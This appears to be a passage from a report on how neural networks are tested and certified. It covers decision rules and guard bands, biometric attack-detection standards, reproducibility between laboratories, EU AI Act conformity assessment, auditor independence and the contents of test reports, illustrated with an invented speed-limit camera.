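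Tamponi and colleagues argue against one threshold for every product, because a useful threshold depends on the system's purpose, its data and the type of model. For example, a video filter for children should block some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through, while a shop may accept false alarms if its system catches most shoplifters. Resistance to deliberate attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter to a researcher forecasting an epidemic. They propose general standards for principles and terms, and separate standards for each field to identify the risks and guide the choice of tests. Developers could add new methods to a shared collection.

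This is a good argument against a universal number, but not against all numbers. The context of a speed-limit camera is well known, so a standard for such cameras could set the fog density, the error limit and the decision rule. Without such a standard, two companies can sell the same kind of camera with different limits and both call their level of robustness appropriate.

### How TÜV Austria sets minimum performance

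The testing company TÜV Austria offers a certification scheme that requires developers to define these terms for each product. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme, which the company has developed with Johannes Kepler University Linz since 2019. The scheme covers software security, ethics, data protection and how well the system works.

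The developer first defines the application domain in three parts:

1. How the inputs arise in practice and where people will use the system.
2. The technical conditions, such as camera settings and image resolution.
3. How to draw a random sample of inputs for the test.

The sampling method can change what a score means. In one example, a network looks for scratches on metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. If testers pick parts at random, a network can score 80% by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If they test equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% requires at least 60% accuracy on red parts.

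Developers should set the minimum performance before or early in development, based on the business purpose, legal obligations and a risk analysis. A statistical test then has to show that the network exceeds this minimum, which amounts to guarded acceptance. If the minimum is 90%, a network that is correct on 94 of 100 samples fails, because a network with a true accuracy of 90% would do at least that well 11.7% of the time. A network that is correct on 188 of 200 samples, which is also 94%, passes because the chance drops to 3.2%.

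When a test covers several requirements, the scheme divides the permitted 5% risk among them. For the speed-limit camera, this would lower the allowed number of errors in fog from 12 to 10. The stricter limit makes sense if the laboratory certifies each weather condition separately, but it is unnecessary if the laboratory certifies only the camera as a whole and requires it to pass in all four conditions. Even without the stricter limit, a camera whose true error rate is too high in any condition has at most a 5% chance of passing in that condition, and so at most a 5% chance of passing overall.

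Schweighofer and colleagues also list mistakes from their audits:

- A developer trained and tested a system on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but planned to use it throughout Europe.
- Instead of collecting images in certain operating conditions, a developer imitated the conditions with image filters.
- The test set was too small for a confident conclusion.
- The developer ignored a pattern of failures in unusual cases because the overall score looked good enough.
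- An explanation showed that the network was looking at the middle of an object, and the developer became overconfident in the network.

They also cite a published example of leakage. The first version of a well-known pneumonia network used 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its developers divided the images at random, so the same patients appeared in both the training and validation data. When they later kept each patient's images in only one set, the network did worse.

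The list is useful, but it doesn't show how often each mistake occurs. Several of the researchers also work for the companies behind the scheme, which may make them optimistic about it. One weakness is that auditors can interpret the text of the domain definition differently. The scheme relies on what an "average informed user" would understand, an idea borrowed from law, but two auditors assessing a speed-limit camera might still disagree about whether "fog" includes a light morning mist.

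### Why biometric testing has settled measures

Tests of how well face and fingerprint systems detect presentation attacks, such as masks or false fingers, are much more uniform than other tests of neural networks. ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test and report this, and IEC (2023) lists a classification of known attack types among its contents. The two main measures are:

APCER = attacks that the system accepts as genuine ÷ all attacks of that type

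BPCER = genuine users that the system takes for attacks ÷ all attempts by genuine users

VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a vendor's guide, advises reading the error rates for attacks and genuine users together, because a system that accepts fewer attacks usually rejects more genuine users. For attacks of similar difficulty, the result is the highest APCER (the share of attacks wrongly accepted) of any type, not the average. If a system accepts 2% of printed photographs and 10% of masks, the result is 10%, because an attacker can choose the mask.

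Industry schemes add the pass marks. In *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2021), the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure login, limited the share of impostor attacks that a complete system could accept to 15% at one certification level and 7% at another. The alliance has since revised the levels. Under its *Biometrics Requirements v4.0* (2024), accredited laboratories do the tests and the alliance issues the certificates. iBeta, in the United States, is one such laboratory and is also accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, according to its *Independent Biometrics Testing & Certifications*.

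Several things probably made this possible. The tester holds the mask, so they always know the right answer. Products from different companies do the same narrow task, so laboratories can reuse their methods. The standard covers only attacks at the sensor, not the security of the whole system. Finally, an industry group that wanted comparable products could set a numerical threshold and refuse certificates to products that didn't meet it.

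Speed-limit cameras meet most of these conditions, so an industry group could agree on the fog densities, stickers and pass/fail limits for testing them. Tests of explanations are harder to standardise because testers rarely know the correct explanation.

Even in biometrics, how informative a pass is depends on the attacks in the test. The FIDO Alliance added deepfake videos to its tests in 2023, and Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up* reports a new level for sophisticated, targeted attacks. Tests can also enroll few people. In 2021 the alliance reduced the number for its attack tests from 25 to 15. Many attempts against the same 15 people are not independent, just as frames from one video are not.

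### Can one score cover all three properties?

*On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes a decision rule for robustness from the French research programme Confiance.ai. The requirement sets a limit on how far the network's behaviour may change at a given strength of disturbance. If the change stays within this limit, the network passes. If the change is slightly too large, the tester can reduce the disturbance until the network meets the limit. This is a good way to find out how much fog, for example, a network can handle. But a network that passes only in thinner fog has not met the original requirement, and the laboratory has to make this clear.

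The method gives a result for robustness only. Customers comparing products might prefer one number that also covers security and explainability, and the points scheme in the German medical project shows how a laboratory could produce one. An invented comparison of two cameras shows the problems:

| Measurement | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|
| Signs read correctly in fog | 99.3% | 97% |
| Robust accuracy under attack | 5% | 43% |
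| Planted markers that the heat map highlights | 90% | 70% |
| Score with equal weights | 64.8 | 70.0 |
| Score with 60% of the weight on explainability and 20% on each of the others | 74.9 | 70.0 |

Which camera ranks first depends on the weights, and the measurements give no basis for choosing them. The percentages also aren't comparable. A robust accuracy of 43% may be respectable for a current network, while an accuracy of 97% in fog means three times as many errors as the company allows. With equal weights, Camera B ranks first even though it fails the fog requirement.

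A combined score can help a customer make a shortlist if the weights reflect that customer's needs. To decide whether a network passes, the laboratory should set a separate limit for each property and require the network to meet every limit, as the speed-limit plan does for the four weather conditions.

### Would another laboratory get the same result?

Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test, and reproducibility is how closely they agree between laboratories. The British Standards Institution's *Guidance on how to conduct round robin tests* explains that both are important for setting margins and tolerances.

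Repeatability is usually good when a laboratory runs the same network on the same photographs with the same software. It is worse for language models, for attacks that start from random points and for explanations that use random samples. Reproducibility is harder to achieve because another laboratory may photograph different signs in different fog.

Two laboratories can reach different verdicts on the same camera even if neither makes a mistake. Suppose the camera's true error rate in fog is 0.7%, and each laboratory tests its own random sample of 2,000 signs. Under guarded acceptance, each passes the camera 36% of the time, so they disagree about 46% of the time. Under simple acceptance, they disagree about 9% of the time.

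It is more informative to compare the measurements. Laboratories often use the normalised error:

normalised error = (result A − result B) ÷ √(U_A² + U_B²)

U_A and U_B are the uncertainties of the two results, usually at 95% confidence. A normalised error between −1 and 1 means the results agree. If one laboratory measures 0.7% ± 0.37% and the other 1.2% ± 0.49%, the normalised error is about −0.8. The measurements agree, even though one camera test passes and the other fails under simple acceptance.

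#### Reference materials

Laboratories check their methods on reference materials, which are objects with known properties. Eurachem's *Interlaboratory comparisons other than proficiency testing* explains that several laboratories can measure a candidate material together to assign it a value. Guthrie (2007) lists the stability of the test objects among the things organisers of a comparison must consider. A neural network is a stable test object because its file doesn't wear out, and every laboratory can have an identical copy. The public networks on RobustBench already serve much like reference materials for attack software.

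A reference dataset checks a network rather than a laboratory. The German metrology institute PTB plans a "golden dataset" for medical AI, according to Photonics BW's *KI in der Medizin läuft sich warm*. PTB staff have tried out their system on public heart scans that medical experts had assessed. PTB would have to keep the test images secret, as with the speed-limit photographs.

#### What comparisons have found

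The clearest example of several laboratories testing the same network is the joint exercise on the language model Llama 3.1 405B, described in the previous section. The American and Singaporean mathematics scores nearly matched after the software correction, but the British score of 94.8% remained 1.6 percentage points below the American one. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports that the American and Singaporean teams used the same worked examples in their prompts, so the British team's different examples may explain some of the gap. One lesson from the exercise was to consider registering the method before the test.

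For image classifiers, the nearest evidence comes from attempts to repeat research. *A Configuration-First Framework for Reproducible, Low-Code Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study that ran the same experiment on four platforms and found statistically significant differences. *AllSummedUp* (2025) cites a 2021 review of language processing in which only 14% of attempts to reproduce a result exactly succeeded, even with access to the original materials. Laboratories don't need an exact match, because two results can differ slightly and still agree within their uncertainties.

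Much of the variation in research also comes from training, because two runs with different random numbers produce different networks. A laboratory that tests a finished camera avoids this variation because the network's weights are fixed. If the laboratory has to train networks itself, for example to measure how easily an attacker could poison the training data, it should repeat the training several times and report the spread of the results.

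Cybersecurity tests depend more on judgement. In *A Framework for Digitalized Quality Management in Cybersecurity Testing Laboratories*, Gatri, Lübeck and Kilic (2026) examined one laboratory's assessment of a connected device. In the draft, 40 requirements were inconclusive and one failed. An internal review changed 38 of the 40 inconclusive results to passes. Gatri and colleagues see this as an improvement, because the reviewers had added evidence and clarified the rules. But all 38 changes favoured the product, and without a second laboratory's assessment nobody can tell whether the new verdicts were right.

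The same laboratory had taken part in a comparison with one other laboratory, but they compared only whether each result was a pass or a fail. This is a weak check, because two laboratories that each pass 95% of requirements at random would still agree on about 90% of them. A better comparison would include devices with known faults and count how many of those faults each laboratory finds.

### Better measurement

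AI evaluation makes little use of measurement theory, according to *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but measurement institutes have started to work on this. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) leads a new Centre for AI Measurement. The centre's government contract runs from April 2026 to March 2030 and is worth £10.5 million before tax, according to Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists more repeatable and comparable tests among the centre's aims.

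*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) argues that better metrology would reduce the need for large safety margins. In the fog test, the guard band uses 0.4 percentage points of a 1% limit. With 8,000 photographs it would shrink to about 0.2 points, but only if label errors and differences in fog between laboratories are too small to offset the reduction in sampling error.

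## When does the law require an outside assessment, and how independent is it?

Under the EU AI Act, most developers of high-risk systems must complete a conformity assessment before they sell the systems or put them into use. This procedure shows whether a product meets specified requirements, and in most cases the developer carries it out alone. The Act requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, only for some biometric systems and for AI in certain regulated products. The notified body can subcontract tests to a laboratory if the developer agrees.

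Four example networks would follow different routes:

| System | Does the AI Act require an outside assessor? | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's network that scores loan applicants | No | 2 December 2027 |
| Network that identifies faces in a crowd | Yes, unless the developer fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | 2 December 2027 |
| Pneumonia network | Yes, because the law on medical devices requires one | 2 August 2028 |
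| Speed-limit camera | No, because vehicles have their own approval law | No date yet |

### Uses that developers assess themselves

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who can get a loan. For every use on the list except biometrics, the developer follows a procedure called internal control. The developer checks that its quality management system, the written procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, meets the Act's requirements. It then checks the technical documentation against the rules on robustness, cybersecurity and other matters, and confirms that its design process and monitoring match the documentation. A bank that builds its own loan network can therefore assess the network itself, and doesn't have to pay a laboratory to test it.

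No outsider later checks whether the bank still follows its procedures. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) criticise this lack of surveillance in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They work for the German accreditation body, so they know the system well but may be inclined to favour outside assessment.

A system for a listed use can also fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The developer makes this judgement itself and has to document it.

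### Biometric systems and the missing standards

The biometric systems on the list identify people at a distance, infer emotions or sort people into categories. A phone that only checks whether a face belongs to its owner is not on the list. A developer may do its own assessment of a listed biometric system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. If the police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

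A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has listed it, the law presumes that any product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. For the AI Act, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have been drafting prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness and prEN 18282 on cybersecurity. The work is late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the delay as one reason for postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

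The Commission wanted the rules to start only after it had confirmed that standards were available. Parliament and the Council rejected this and set fixed dates, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rules could therefore start before the standards are ready. If they do, and there are no common specifications either, every developer of a listed biometric system would need an outside assessor. Once the standards exist, many developers could do without one, so outside assessments of biometric systems will probably become rarer.

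CEN/CLC/TR 17894, a technical report from December 2024, reviews how assessors could apply existing methods to AI and where those methods fall short. It identifies ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, as the preferred standard for outside bodies that assess high-risk systems. That helps an accreditation body decide how to examine a certifier, but the report doesn't fill the gap because it doesn't specify how many misread signs a laboratory can accept.

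### AI in regulated products

If a network is part of a lift, a medical device or another regulated product, the developer follows the procedure in that product's law, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. The network counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the product's law requires an outside assessment.

Jacobs and colleagues mapped these procedures. Most of the product laws draw on eight standard modules, lettered A to H. For some protective equipment, for example, the manufacturer combines modules B and C. A notified body examines the product type, and the manufacturer then ensures that its products match that type. Nobody from outside has to audit the manufacturer's quality management system.

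Jacobs and colleagues consider this inadequate for AI because a single inspection can't show how a company deals with a network that keeps learning or behaves unexpectedly. Their argument is strongest for products that change often. If the weights are fixed, a good test describes the version on sale, but how carefully the company tests the next version depends on its procedures.

The July regulation has closed this gap. An assessment of a regulated product must now include the quality management system, even if the product's own law does not require it. Jacobs and colleagues had also warned that the Commission's proposal would allow some assessors to audit the company without testing the AI system. The final text prevents this by keeping the provisions on testing.

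Other gaps remain. If the law covering a product requires no outside assessment, adding a neural network does not make the product high-risk, even if the network makes it more dangerous. Most custom-made medical devices are also exempt from outside assessment. In an example from Jacobs and colleagues, custom-made software escapes the high-risk rules altogether even though its advice on diagnosis or treatment could lead to a patient's death. They think lawmakers probably did not intend this, but the July regulation did not change it.

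The speed-limit camera is in a different group because the Act leaves vehicles to their own approval law. The EU will have to amend that law to take account of the Act's requirements, but Jacobs and colleagues found no timetable for this. The July regulation moved machinery into the same group, but with a deadline. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

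### The new dates and products already on sale

The rules for listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026 but have been delayed by 16 months. The rules for regulated products have been delayed by 12 months. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, still gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

Many systems will go without assessment for longer. If a developer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. A company that sells its first face-recognition system in November 2027 could therefore sell thousands more of the same model in 2028. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

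This exemption gives developers a reason to avoid significant changes, including some that would make a network more robust. It also makes the version number in a test report more important, because a buyer needs to know whether the design has changed since it was first sold.

### What a notified body may demand

Annex VII of the Act describes the assessment by a notified body, which examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation. Its powers increase as the need for evidence grows:

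1. It can get full access to the training, validation and test data where this is relevant, but only as far as its task requires. The developer may provide this access remotely.
2. It can ask the developer for more evidence or more tests.
3. If the developer's tests do not satisfy it, it has to carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
4. It can get access to the model, including its parameters, if this is necessary and all other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. It has to give reasons for the request.

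This order does not suit tests of resistance to attack. A laboratory would want the weights at the start, because attacks that use them are usually stronger, but the notified body gets them last. In its request, the body could argue that even if attacks using only the model's outputs fail, stronger ones might still succeed. The Act does not specify how many attacks must fail first.

After approving a system, the notified body audits the company periodically, can visit the premises where the company designs and tests the system, and may test the system again during these audits. If the training data did not meet the requirements, the company has to retrain the network before applying for a new assessment.

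The Act already gave notified bodies the same powers over data, tests and model access when they assess AI in regulated products. The July regulation kept those powers and added the periodic audits. Neither the powers nor the audits apply when a developer assesses its own system without a notified body.

#### Who can act as a notified body?

An accredited organisation, such as DEKRA or the British Standards Institution, becomes a notified body only when a member state designates it and notifies the Commission. The notification uses codes to specify which kinds of AI the organisation may assess. One code covers remote biometric identification, another machine learning on images and video, and a third emerging technologies, including agents. The Commission's public database, NANDO, lists notified bodies and their scopes, and a developer should check it before signing a contract.

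Bodies that already assess medical devices or other regulated products can assess the AI in them for now, if an authority has checked their independence and competence. They have to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for products take effect. If many wait until the deadline, national authorities may struggle to process the applications in time. The European Union acknowledges that member states have been slow to set up the authorities and assessment systems the Act requires.

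### Outside assessment under other rules

The EU's Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Unlike the AI Act, it makes the technology itself a reason for an outside assessment. The wording leaves it unclear whether the requirement covers a robot whose network stops learning before it is sold.

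The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result, and the same auditor may not audit a company for more than ten years in a row. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. The audit covers the company's legal duties, so it need not include a robustness test of any neural network.

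Britain has tried to encourage outside assessment by supporting the companies that offer it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, which covers ways to check and communicate whether AI is trustworthy. It valued their contribution to the economy at about £1.01 billion in 2024 and suggested that this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, which would require growth of about 30% a year. Independent firms made up a relatively small share of the market, so the market's size is a poor measure of how much outside testing takes place. The government that published the roadmap has since left office.

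#### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can do this, including by using external evaluators. A company that doesn't follow the code must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

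The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, wants to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators need expertise in the risk they are assessing and should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. These criteria are hard to define because an evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer depends on it even if neither owns a share in the other. The AI Office says its views may still change.

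### Can an assessor be independent of the company that pays it?

A developer that needs a notified body can normally choose any with the right designation, and the developer pays the fee. Jacobs and colleagues note that legal scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with developers. An assessor that fails many products may lose customers to a more lenient competitor. Assessors can please a customer without falsifying anything, by running a weaker attack, accepting a smaller sample or relying on the developer's own tests.

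Even strict laboratories can't prevent a developer from hiring several of them and showing customers only a favourable report. A network with a true error rate of exactly 1% has about a 4% chance of passing the fog test with a guard band. If five honest laboratories each test it on different photographs, the chance that at least one passes it is about 18%.

The best evidence that it matters who pays the auditor comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and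 had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors gave far fewer false passes, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment shows that private auditors can report much more accurately when the company they audit neither chooses nor pays them. It changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered. Auditors of neural networks in Europe also work under different supervision.

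#### Accreditation, liability and supervision

In the European system, a notified body must be independent of the developer and its competitors, must not offer consultancy that conflicts with its judgement, and must normally have liability insurance. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the accreditation standards for notified bodies are generally well suited to AI.

A developer must also declare that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another about refusals. These rules make it harder to shop around for a certificate. They don't cover ordinary laboratory tests done before the application, so it makes sense for a notified body to ask for every report the developer commissioned, including those with poor results.

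Accreditation is better at detecting poor procedures than lenient judgements. An accreditation body can see from the records that a laboratory ran 100 steps of PGD, but somebody has to run a better attack to find out whether it would have fooled the network. Accreditation bodies could test assessors by giving them networks with known weaknesses and checking whether they find the weaknesses.

Liability gives developers a reason to want a strict assessor. Jacobs and colleagues warn that CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU law, does not protect the manufacturer from claims for damage. A company whose medical neural network injures a patient may have to pay even if the network passed its assessment. Liability is a weaker incentive when victims can't trace the harm. For example, someone wrongly flagged by a face-recognition system may never learn why a guard stopped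 them.

The third safeguard is supervision by public authorities, which can investigate products and order companies to withdraw them. Unlike notified bodies, these authorities don't compete for the developer's business. But they usually act after the product has reached users, and they need staff who can repeat a difficult test.

#### A small exception in the July regulation

The July regulation makes the AI Office responsible for outside assessments of a few kinds of high-risk systems before they go on sale. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with several exceptions, and systems built into the largest online platforms. The Commission, rather than the developer, chooses a notified body to do the work on its behalf. The developer still pays the body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly.

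The assessor therefore has a reason to satisfy the Commission as well as the developer. The arrangement will probably apply mainly to biometric systems, because other listed uses need no outside assessment and AI in regulated products is mostly excluded. It could still show whether assessors become stricter when the developer doesn't choose them.

### NVIDIA's laboratory

NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab inspects machines that other companies build with NVIDIA's products. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in these companies' success, and it would be responsible for any fault in the NVIDIA technology they share. Buyers should therefore ask what kind of independence an accreditation covers.

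ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, traditionally distinguishes three types:

- Type A bodies are independent of everyone who designs, makes, supplies or uses the items they inspect.
- Type B bodies are separate units that inspect only for the organisation they belong to.
- Type C bodies may belong to a company that designs or supplies such items and may inspect for other companies, as long as they keep the two jobs separate.

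ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) says that the accreditation verifies "competence, consistency, and impartiality", but does not name a type. Type C seems to fit best, because NVIDIA supplies technology for the machines and the lab inspects them for other companies. A buyer should confirm the type in the lab's accreditation documents. Type C accreditation would mean that the lab has safeguards against NVIDIA's influence, but not that it is independent of NVIDIA.

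The lab's close connection to the platform also has an advantage, since its inspectors can probably get technical information that outsiders would struggle to obtain. ANSI describes the inspections as a foundation for future certification. A certifier without ties to NVIDIA could use the lab's findings and repeat the most important tests, especially those that might reveal faults in the Halos products.

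### Proposals for auditing the leading AI companies

A similar conflict arises with the companies that build the most capable models, because outside assessors often depend on them for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. It proposes audits of the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally.

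To make auditors more independent, they want public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies they audit. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of company accounts, could revoke the accreditation of audit firms that do poor work.

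They also propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for all developers of leading models. At level 2, which they want the most advanced companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, but at level 4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

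The levels would help readers of an audit, because "independently audited" can mean anything from a few days with a public chatbot to months inside the company. The proposal's weak point is payment, a problem it identifies but leaves to others. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could benefit if audits became standard. That is a good reason for the body that oversees auditors to include people with no stake in auditing.

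## What does a test report contain, and who receives it?

A laboratory sends its report to the customer who ordered the test, and that customer normally decides who else may read it. Clause 7.8 of ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, sets out what the report has to contain. The clause covers every kind of test, so it doesn't name several things that a laboratory has to add when it tests neural networks.

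### The reporting clause

The clause lists 16 items for every report (Tomase, 2024, *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Section 7.8 "Reporting of Results"*). Some are simple, such as a title, the names of the laboratory and the customer, the test dates and the name of the person who authorised the report. Others need more thought when the product contains a neural network.

The laboratory has to describe the tested item unambiguously, name the method and report every departure from it. Suppose it planned to photograph snowy signs in three regions, but snow fell in only two. The results may still be useful, but readers need to know that one region is missing.

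Each report also needs a statement that the results relate only to the items tested. In *42.1 Question on Reporting*, European Accreditation rejects a laboratory's argument that printing the product's serial number is enough, and doesn't allow a customer to waive the statement either. The statement makes it harder for a company to sell version 2.4 of a network with a report on version 2.3. NIST's *ISO/IEC 17025 Crosswalk* (2018) recommends adding that nobody may reproduce only part of the report without the laboratory's written approval. Otherwise the camera company could print the page on clear weather and leave out the one on fog.

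The laboratory must mark any data the customer supplied and add a disclaimer if errors in them could affect the results. If the customer chose the test images, the report must state that the results apply to the sample as received. Assessors of one accredited laboratory noted that its clients were in effect declaring their own compliance through checklists, according to *A Digitalized Quality-Management Framework and Automation-Ready Compliance Architecture for Cybersecurity Testing Laboratories* (2026).

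The laboratory must report the measurement uncertainty if that uncertainty affects a verdict. When it reports a verdict, it must identify the results the verdict covers, the requirement and the decision rule. It may add opinions, such as why the network failed, but it must mark them as opinions, base them on the results and record its reasons. Only staff it has authorised to give opinions may release them.

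### What to add for a neural network

The clause also requires all information "necessary for the interpretation of the results". For a neural network, that should include:

- A hash, or fingerprint, of the weights file. Companies often convert weights to a more compact format before loading them into a product, which changes the hash and sometimes the outputs. The laboratory should therefore calculate the hash from the file in the camera, not from the one the developer sent.
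- The origin of the test data: who collected them, where and when, who labelled them, and how the laboratory checked for overlap with the training data.
- The random seeds, which are the starting values for the random numbers in the test. The same seed can give different results on another processor or software version, so the laboratory should also keep the altered images themselves.
- The attack settings, including the software library and its version, the limit on the change, the number of steps and restarts, and any adaptation to the product's defences.
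- The limits of the tested domain, in physical units where possible.

### A specimen report

Everything in this one-page report on the speed-limit camera is invented. The results for clear weather and fog are those from earlier sections.

| Test report 2026-031 | Invented specimen |
|---|---|
| Laboratory and customer | Example Test Laboratory, 1 Sample Street; Example Camera Company, 2 Sample Street |
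| Dates | Camera received 3 November 2025; tests 10 November 2025 to 27 February 2026, at the laboratory and on public roads; report issued 20 March 2026 |
| Item tested | Camera, image software, network weights and processor, all version 2.3. Hash of the weights in the camera: see annex A |
| Method | Laboratory procedure NN-07 and the test plan of 20 October 2025 |
| Departures from the plan | Snow photographs come from two regions instead of three |
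| Test data | New photographs of 2,000 different signs in each weather condition. Two people labelled each photograph and a third settled disagreements |
| Data from the customer | Training records, which the laboratory used to exclude roads in the training data. Errors in these records could hide an overlap |
| Conditions | Daylight; signs 10 to 50 metres away; visibility in fog 60 to 200 metres |
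| Signs wrong out of 2,000, with upper 95% limit on the error rate | Clear weather 4 (0.5%); rain 7 (0.7%); fog 14 (1.1%); snow 9 (0.8%) |
| Signs right under attack | 50 out of 1,000 (5%). A stronger attack could lower this figure |
| Attack settings | Each colour value changed by at most 8 steps out of 255; AutoAttack, then PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts, adapted to the image software. Software versions and seeds: see annex B |
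| Requirement | At most 1% of signs wrong in each weather condition, set by the customer. No limit under attack |
| Decision rule | Guarded acceptance: at most 12 errors on 2,000 signs. A network with a true error rate above 1% passes at most 5% of the time |
| Statement of conformity | Clear weather, rain and snow: pass. Fog: fail. Camera as a whole: fail |
| Opinion, not a test result | Most errors in fog were on distant signs. Training on more photographs of this kind might help |
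| Not tested | Night, dirty lenses, stickers on signs, explanations |
| Validity | These results relate only to the items tested |
| Authorised by | A. Example, head of testing. End of report |

The row on the decision rule explains why a camera with a measured error rate of 0.7% failed a limit of 1%. The table omits the 43% robust accuracy from an earlier section because that figure is for a retrained network, which would need its own report.

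### From the draft to the retest

Test facilities describe what customers get in fairly general terms. The Poznan Supercomputing and Networking Center offers agrifoodTEF's service *Testing security and robustness of AI systems*, which usually takes two to 12 weeks. The report normally starts with an executive summary, then covers the vulnerabilities found, the related threats, the risk levels and suggested remedies. Customers can also arrange status meetings. The centre works to ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management, so a customer who wants a report that follows ISO/IEC 17025 should ask for one.

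At LNE, the customer first attends several meetings to agree on the dataset and the procedure. In *Evaluation of AI solutions performance based on testing datasets*, agrifoodTEF promises a detailed quantitative and qualitative analysis of the AI's "strengths". Customers may want to check that the analysis also covers weaknesses.

Many laboratories show the developer a draft before they issue the report. The developer may notice a mistake, such as a wrong camera setting, and the laboratory should then repeat the affected tests and record the change. The verdict should not change just because the developer dislikes it. ISO/IEC 17025 requires an authorised person to review the results before release. If the laboratory corrects an issued report, it must identify the change. A complete replacement needs its own number and a reference to the original.

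Version 2.4 of the network needs a new report, not a correction to the report on version 2.3. Suppose the company trains the network on more foggy photographs and asks for a retest. The laboratory should use new photographs, especially if it gave the company the 14 images that the network misread. It should also repeat the tests in all four weather conditions, because training can change every weight. Version 2.4 might make only six errors in fog but fail because it makes 13 in snow.

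The laboratory should also list the earlier reports in the new one, so that readers know how many attempts the company needed.

Suggesting remedies can create a conflict of interest, because a laboratory that designs a repair in detail and then tests it is judging its own work. It's safer for the laboratory to describe the fault and leave the repair to the developer or another company.

### How test results become legal evidence

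For a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, the test report becomes part of the technical documentation, which the developer uses to demonstrate compliance. Annex IV of the Act requires test logs and all test reports, dated and signed. Read literally, this includes reports with poor results, although an assessor may not notice if one is missing.

The EU AI Act doesn't specify which test supports which requirement. Researchers at the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology and the Research Institutes of Sweden mapped its legal duties to practical checks in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025). The paper divides the duties into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements, and assigns 66 verification activities to them. Each activity examines one or more of the data, the model, the company's processes and the final product.

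They also label each of the 66 activities as a test or a control, meaning a check of procedures, documents or safeguards. Only 13 are tests, so a laboratory's measurements make up a small part of the evidence, and most of the rest has to come from the developer's own records.

They tried the mapping on a system under development with Scania, a Swedish truck maker. It uses machine learning to detect cyberattacks on the networks that connect a vehicle's electronic components. These are some of the links between evidence and law:

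| Evidence in the Scania case | Activity in the mapping | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with heavy simulated network traffic | Stress testing | Robustness, Article 15 |
| Artificial attacks, including manipulated timing messages | Red teaming | Robustness, Article 15 |
| SHAP scores for the features behind each alarm | Explanation of outputs | Transparency, Article 13 |
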